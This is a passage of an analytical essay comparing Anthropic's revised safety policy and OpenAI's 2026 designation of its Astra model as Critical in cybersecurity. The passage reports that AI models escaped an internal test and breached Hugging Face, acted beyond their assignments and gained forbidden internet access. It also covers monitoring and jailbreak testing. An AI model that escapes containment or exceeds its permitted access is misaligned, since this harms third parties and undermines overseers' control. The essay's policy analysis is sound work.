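Karnofsky blamed the way he and others had chosen the targets. They had asked what would make the risk low, but not what a company could achieve. He had expected companies to object to impossible requirements and revise their policies as they learned. Instead, people came to see Anthropic's policy as hard promises that were very difficult to change.

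The ASL-4 target also affected how Anthropic judged its models. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Staff knew that the opposite finding could force a pause, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

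His report of the pressure deserves more weight than his assurance about the results. It was awkward for him to admit that his employer assessed safety under such pressure, although the admission also supported the rewrite he wanted. His assurance deserves less weight because people under pressure are poorly placed to judge whether they gave in to it. Anthropic may have made an honest mistake when it counted an unclear survey answer about Opus 4.6 as a "no", but such pressure would encourage that kind of mistake.

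If Karnofsky is right, the critics are slightly wrong, because a clause can bind before the safeguards are built if staff can finish them in time. Anthropic had not built the ASL-3 safeguards when it first committed to them in 2023, and the commitment still drove the work. The critics are closer to right about ASL-4, where the commitment created little urgency and a strong incentive to argue.

### The grey zone

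Karnofsky also argued that a pause would achieve little because of the "grey zone", his term for the situation where a company cannot make a good case that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. Opus 4 was still in the grey zone nine months after its release.

Under a default, the developer must apply the higher tier for as long as its model stays in the grey zone. The developer can sustain this if the safeguards exist, but if the tier requires a pause, its losses keep growing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the developer lost 20 for each month of delay, so it would lose 480 over a two-year pause, compared with 10 for arguing that the model is below the threshold.

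METR's original proposal for these policies allowed a developer facing reckless competitors to keep scaling in some circumstances, but it had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated what capability tests could show. A company with ambiguous test results cannot honestly announce that it has found an immediate danger. If Anthropic paused anyway, he expected it to look deluded while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit.

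However, Anthropic had expected a long period of uncertainty when it wrote version 2.2, and it included the default to deal with that. The new difficulty was that caution meant applying a tier that might require a pause of several years.

A company could limit that downside by promising a fixed-length delay or a restricted release whenever it cannot rule out a severe risk. Karnofsky would probably object that even a limited promise can force the wrong action when circumstances change. He thought a unilateral pause might be a good idea one day, but had very little confidence that he could specify the conditions in advance.

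### Whether the old promise bound Anthropic

Some commenters on Karnofsky's post thought the old policy had never committed Anthropic to anything, because the company could rewrite it. Karnofsky replied that the rewrite had been long and difficult, so it was wrong to say Anthropic could change the policy at any time.

He has a point about major revisions, but Anthropic amended its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, so it could change some important provisions when it needed to. Even a slow process gives limited protection if the company sees a threshold coming, because a developer with a year's notice can use that time either to build the safeguards or to remove the requirement.

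Others complained that Anthropic had misled people. One commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies.

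The old wording supports the critics. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. An ordinary reader would take that as a promise to wait for those safeguards.

But Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

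Because of this exception, Anthropic had not promised to pause under all circumstances, but the old policy was still not equivalent to the new one. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to identify a competitor that met the condition and then press the government to act. Anthropic removed the commitment in Version 3.0 before reporting any such case.

Karnofsky had considered waiting to make the change until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it partly because he feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute change to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund worried that companies might use the early change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

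Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organization GovAI, were initially rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections.

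Their most useful criticism was that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without much added burden. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Anthropic would then have had some firm requirements even though it could not reach the higher tier.

### Better judgments or fewer constraints?

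Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in Risk Reports because an alarming conclusion would no longer trigger a pause. Critics object that this removes the bias against alarming conclusions by removing the constraint. A developer that loses nothing by admitting that its model has crossed a threshold has no reason to deny it, but the admission alone doesn't protect anyone.

An honest report can still help if someone else acts on it. Karnofsky hoped that public assessments would build support for regulation, and agreed that society could not leave safety to the companies. Williams and Freund doubted that a report in which a company admitted unacceptable risk but defended the release would alarm people as much as a pause would.

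Anthropic could instead have addressed the bias by keeping the consequence and letting an outsider judge the evidence. It recommended something similar for the industry, writing that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But version 3.0 required an outside review only when a Risk Report covered highly capable models and Anthropic had significantly redacted the public version. The reviewer could criticize the company but not stop a release. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic had little experience with such reviews and that suitable, independent reviewers were hard to find.

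The rewrite still leaves Anthropic some reasons to play down a risk. A worrying report might upset customers, investors or regulators. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models make the added risk small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Its executives can avoid needing that approval by concluding that the overall risk is low.

### Four revisions by July

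Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its promises required a pause. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports without management's consent and to approve the reviewers. The Trust still could not use that power to block a release.

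In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The original threshold covered models that significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19, but replacing a leading specialist is harder than providing significant help, so it is unclear whether a model would reach the new threshold sooner.

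Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, gave the automated research threshold two alternative tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers it crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold improvement. The second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue steadily instead of accelerating. The test is a fair way to define runaway self-improvement,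 but it gives little warning that a company has come to depend on AI for its research.

Anthropic had also promised to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but version 3.4 guaranteed them to only 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. As a result, fewer employees can check the full argument.

Progress on the Roadmap offers some support for Karnofsky's theory of achievable targets. Two early successes, launching security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, show little because a company can launch a project whenever it likes. A later, harder goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. In February, Anthropic had moderate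 confidence that it could do this by January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run that year. Anthropic set and graded this goal itself, and the work improved safeguards it already had.

### What Anthropic admitted in its Risk Reports

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also discussed an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

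Some of its disclosures were embarrassing, and a company that wanted only to reassure readers would have had good reason to omit them. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Another disclosure was that Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production training run.

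But Anthropic had also been candid under the old policy, when it admitted that its case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was tenuous. The new policy no longer penalized an unwelcome conclusion, but in the first Risk Report, from February, Anthropic still relied on the staff survey. An outside reviewer, METR, had to point out that the survey was too weak to support its conclusion. METR later issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

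In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

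Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding them. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but they published it without redactions or changes to their conclusions.

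A second review followed in November, this time with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR presented this as a qualification to its agreement, which suggests that Anthropic had thought it less likely that the models had crossed the threshold.

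So Anthropic seems more willing to disclose incidents and modest increases in risk than it was in its old determinations. There is weaker evidence that it has become more candid in its judgments about thresholds, where Karnofsky had felt the pressure. Changing a risk rating from "very low" to "low" also does the company little harm, and candor will be harder if it has grounds to call a risk high.

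### Holding models back without the clause

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive security work, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities. The old default would not have required this, because version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattack capabilities. Version 3.0 had none either. The restriction shows that Anthropic would hold back a model when no threshold required it, but not what the company would have done at CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5.

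Anthropic went further on November 30, announcing a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the work included safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Eadicicco (2026) described the delay in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

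This counts against the view that a company will delay a model only if a rule makes it, although Anthropic also had reputational reasons to act because it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. That is some evidence against Karnofsky's fear that slowing down alone would badly damage Anthropic. But it does not prove that the delay did Anthropic no harm, and six weeks is far shorter than the pause of several years that Karnofsky had in mind.

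In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, embedded outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. The proposal partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Amodei described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalize over time.

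For now, the length of the delay depends on the company's judgment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have lifted a restriction imposed because ASL-3 safeguards were missing only after showing that it met a written standard. Amodei said he could extend the November delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

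## Astra and OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity tier, July to September 2026

Anthropic dropped its default before it ever had to apply a tier it had not finished defining. OpenAI kept its rule for unfinished tiers, and in August 2026 it had to decide whether to apply that rule to a model called Astra. It announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, a level for which it had never published safeguards, and paused some of its work. This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the critics' claim, because OpenAI seems to have accepted a higher tier before that tier's safeguards were ready.

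### What the framework requires at Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. It can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software maker does not yet know about) of "all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

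At that point OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical. Further development must then meet those standards, with safeguards in place that sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's leadership decides what the standards are and whether they have been met, though the board can reverse its decisions.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it would update the framework again before any model reached Critical. A finished standard for Critical safeguards would have made the halt unnecessary, but the framework's appendix still described safeguards only for High.

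The framework is also unclear about models that OpenAI cannot rule out as Critical. They might fall under the halt, which applies to models that reach Critical, or under the requirement for extra safeguards during development, which applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal cybersecurity test and breached Hugging Face's systems. The company called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said that the stronger model that had acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The prototype carried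 out most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. Calvin thought the prototype looked "awfully like" a match for the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the breach did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston agreed that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he thought this was open to dispute because the breach might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

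Johnston's doubt applies only to the first definition of Critical. The second does not mention severity, and it fits the incident better because OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken dangerous actions that no human directed. OpenAI could still have questioned whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, or whether the joint work of many copies of a model counts as the capability of one. The reduced safeguards would not have been a good defense, because the framework calls for testing versions of models that almost never refuse, to find out what they can do.

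OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the Critical standard. In August, it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September, it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it apparently never gave the prototype that designation. OpenAI may have thought the framework did not cover the prototype. The framework covers an agent used only inside the company if the agent substantially advances the frontier, and OpenAI decides whether it does.

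Deactivating the prototype probably protected people at least as well as designating it Critical would have. But it also let OpenAI leave open whether the prototype had reached the Critical threshold. A Critical finding would have led outsiders to ask which other models in training were equally capable.

### August 7

OpenAI had begun slowing its research before it designated Astra. At the Black Hat security conference that week, Michael Dalton of its technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the same few days, OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large advances in hacking and in long coding tasks. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier, and it announced this the next day.

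Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The designation was precautionary, since OpenAI described its results as preliminary and did not claim to have shown that Astra was Critical. OpenAI required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

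OpenAI had already built the safeguards against misuse when it designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it was still introducing and testing the new controls for Astra. It could have kept Astra at High while it gathered firmer results, because its framework has no default-to-higher-tier clause.

The main events took less than seven weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
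| July 21 | Disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
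| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

### What stopped, and what it cost

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run beyond the two weeks, while it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. On August 18, it reported that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. It was moving safety and alignment work first.

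The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total cost. Its most specific figure was for monitoring, which it estimated took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is the computing a model does when it runs, as opposed to when it learns). The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if, hypothetically, a quarter of OpenAI's inference needed monitoring, the extra compute would equal 5 percent of all its inference. The overhead also varied a great deal between workloads.

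Forlini reported that experts told Fortune the computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This cost came from the breach, so OpenAI would have faced it whatever tier it chose for Astra.

The length of the release delay is unknown. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the designation, but OpenAI had not given a release date, so the delay may have been much shorter. If Astra would otherwise have come out in early August, the delay was about four weeks.

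Some burdens continued after the release. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the launch version to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI reached a firm conclusion within four weeks. Its system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests including some by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

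| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

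Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thought this score might be inflated, because Astra may have seen the flaws during training. In one task it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

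The most persuasive evidence came from tests against widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, standard research tools and a goal, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control in under 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software makers.

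The operating system result largely resolves the doubt about severity that Johnston raised in July. But the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's experts described success against only two. Irregular found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

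A developer that wanted to keep Astra at High could have used those results to argue for it. OpenAI instead concluded that Astra belonged in the higher tier, whereas Anthropic had left that question open for Claude Opus 4. The difference is partly because hacking is easier to test than weapons development. A working attack on a real browser directly proves the ability, but nobody can let a novice try to build a biological weapon as a test.

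By September 1, however, the finding had little downside for OpenAI. OpenAI announced it four days after restarting the large training run, in the same post as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. We would expect that timing if the critics were right. The precautionary designation of August 7 is better evidence against them, because OpenAI still had work to do when it made that designation.

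### Safeguards that OpenAI specified and judged itself

OpenAI planned for people using Astra to attack others and for Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorized. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks more reliably. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

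OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra and limited who within the company could use them. Each new version had to pass alignment tests before staff could work with it. Automated monitors checked all of Astra's tool use inside the company, and the most serious alerts went to people who were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to most of its customers' work with Astra.

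OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behavior behind the July incident. In simulated hacking tests without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked infrastructure outside its assignment in more than half the cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this was limited evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. It also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakened one of the protections it relied on.

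OpenAI's leadership decided that these safeguards were sufficient, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can read a summary of the evidence, but they have no detailed standard to compare it with. OpenAI came closest to publishing one on September 1, when it wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" serious misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model. It did not specify how often the safeguards could fail.

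Stein-Perlman pointed out this weakness in April 2025, when he complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document was not much of a commitment. Astra's security has the same problem. OpenAI listed the kinds of controls that protected the weights, but not the kind of attacker they were supposed to stop. Anthropic never finished its ASL-4 standard either, but it had at least named states as the attackers to stop. Karnofsky thought stopping them would require something like a long pause.

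OpenAI was free to choose a target it could reach in weeks. There is no evidence that it chose a low target so that it could release Astra, and it added substantial protections. But a company that defines a tier when it already has a finished model to release is under pressure to decide that whatever it can build soon is enough.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI continued the training and testing of Astra that met the new controls and held back the rest. Once OpenAI had decided to treat Astra as possibly Critical, a strict reading of the framework would have required it to stop all work on the model until it had specified the standard.

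OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. It could argue that only the rule on extra safeguards applied, because it had not found in August that Astra was Critical. "Cannot rule out" would then have had weaker consequences at Critical than at High, where OpenAI had applied the tier's misuse safeguards in full. Or OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on August 7 were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. But it was still defining and strengthening its requirements on August 18, so the standard was incomplete when OpenAI allowed that work to continue.

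OpenAI also had a practical reason to continue some work, because it had to run Astra to find out whether the model was Critical and whether its safeguards worked. The framework does not define "development", and it would be odd to read the word as forbidding safety tests. The need for testing does not justify ordinary training, though, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run before publishing its requirements for a Critical model.

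Regulators may also be unable to directly enforce the stricter reading. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework included practices that went beyond legal requirements, and the halt may be one of them.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or restricting some releases but that "neither is stopping." Anthropic, which had dropped its own pause commitment in February, said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

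### The rule or the incident?

The Hugging Face breach might have led OpenAI to do much of this even without a framework. The breach showed that the company's test environments could not contain its models, and OpenAI would have needed to fix them before continuing. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had added urgency.

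The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident led to the best-known pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it had started by August 4, before OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused this training after the incident to strengthen its systems, and that the pause included some of Astra's training.

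Because of the designation, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools after August 7. For other models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring only during training and tests. Astra work also had to meet the strictest security requirements, and much of it was still paused on August 18 as a result. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It is less clear why OpenAI held the largest run, because it linked its slowdown to both the incident and Astra.

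In the earlier example with invented costs, accepting the higher tier costs about 20 in total, with about 18 for a 27-day delay and 2 for running the safeguards. Arguing for the lower tier costs only 10, so a developer in OpenAI's position should have argued. But that figure is based on outsiders doing little more than complaining. After July, experts were quoting OpenAI's own definition of Critical and asking why it had not acted. A second incident involving a model that OpenAI had just declared to be below Critical would have been disastrous for the company. If the scrutiny and the risk of a second incident more than doubled the expected cost of arguing, accepting the higher tier would have cost less.

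On this explanation, the breach made it dangerous for OpenAI to rely on a weak argument, and critics knew from the published threshold what to ask for. Without the threshold, OpenAI might still have tightened its security, but it would have had less reason to announce that a model might be Critical, or to settle the question a few weeks later.

### Was the designation late?

Critics who thought the July models already belonged in the Critical tier had reason to see the August announcement as overdue. It came 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach and concerned a different model. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

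OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Its monitoring covered many of its training runs but not the tests in which the breach began. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned internal safeguards of this kind.

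The signs in May were a reason to check whether the prototype had reached the Critical threshold. They did not prove that it had, and escaping a test does not by itself make a model Critical. OpenAI would have looked more cautious if it had designated a model Critical in June, before a breach made the danger public.

The criticism is weaker for Astra itself, because OpenAI announced the designation within days of the test results and there is no public evidence that it knew earlier how capable Astra was.

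### An exception, with limits

The Astra case disproves the strict form of the critics' claim, that default-to-higher-tier clauses bind only when the higher-tier safeguards are already built. OpenAI accepted a higher tier under uncertainty when it had neither published a standard for that tier nor finished the safeguards, and it then held back some of its work on its most important upcoming model.

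The Astra case is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay. OpenAI had started tightening its security before the designation, so it was probably weeks from having safeguards it considered adequate. OpenAI could also decide for itself when they were adequate. Nobody knows what it would have done if the Critical tier had required protection against states, or if the breach had never happened.

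OpenAI's next releases count slightly against the claim, because OpenAI kept them in the lower tier even though it had just built the Critical safeguards for Astra. On September 22, it added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, treated them as High in cybersecurity, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Anthropic had made a similar choice with Claude Sonnet 4. The Critical safeguards are expensive to run, so OpenAI's decision could reflect cost as well as capability.

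Outside scrutiny of the Critical decision has been limited. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident and published their own report on August 26, but it covered the behavior of the July models, not Astra's tier. OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies to test Astra, but the only outside results in the system card's section on cyber capabilities are Irregular's. Irregular tested what Astra could do, and the four companies that looked for jailbreaks tested one part of its defenses. None of them had a published Critical standard to judge the safeguards against.

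OpenAI does not appear to have released the revised Preparedness Framework it announced in August. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra as Critical and released it first. Until OpenAI publishes the new version, outsiders will not know whether the next Critical model must have the same protections as Astra, or whether OpenAI would again let some development continue while it builds them.
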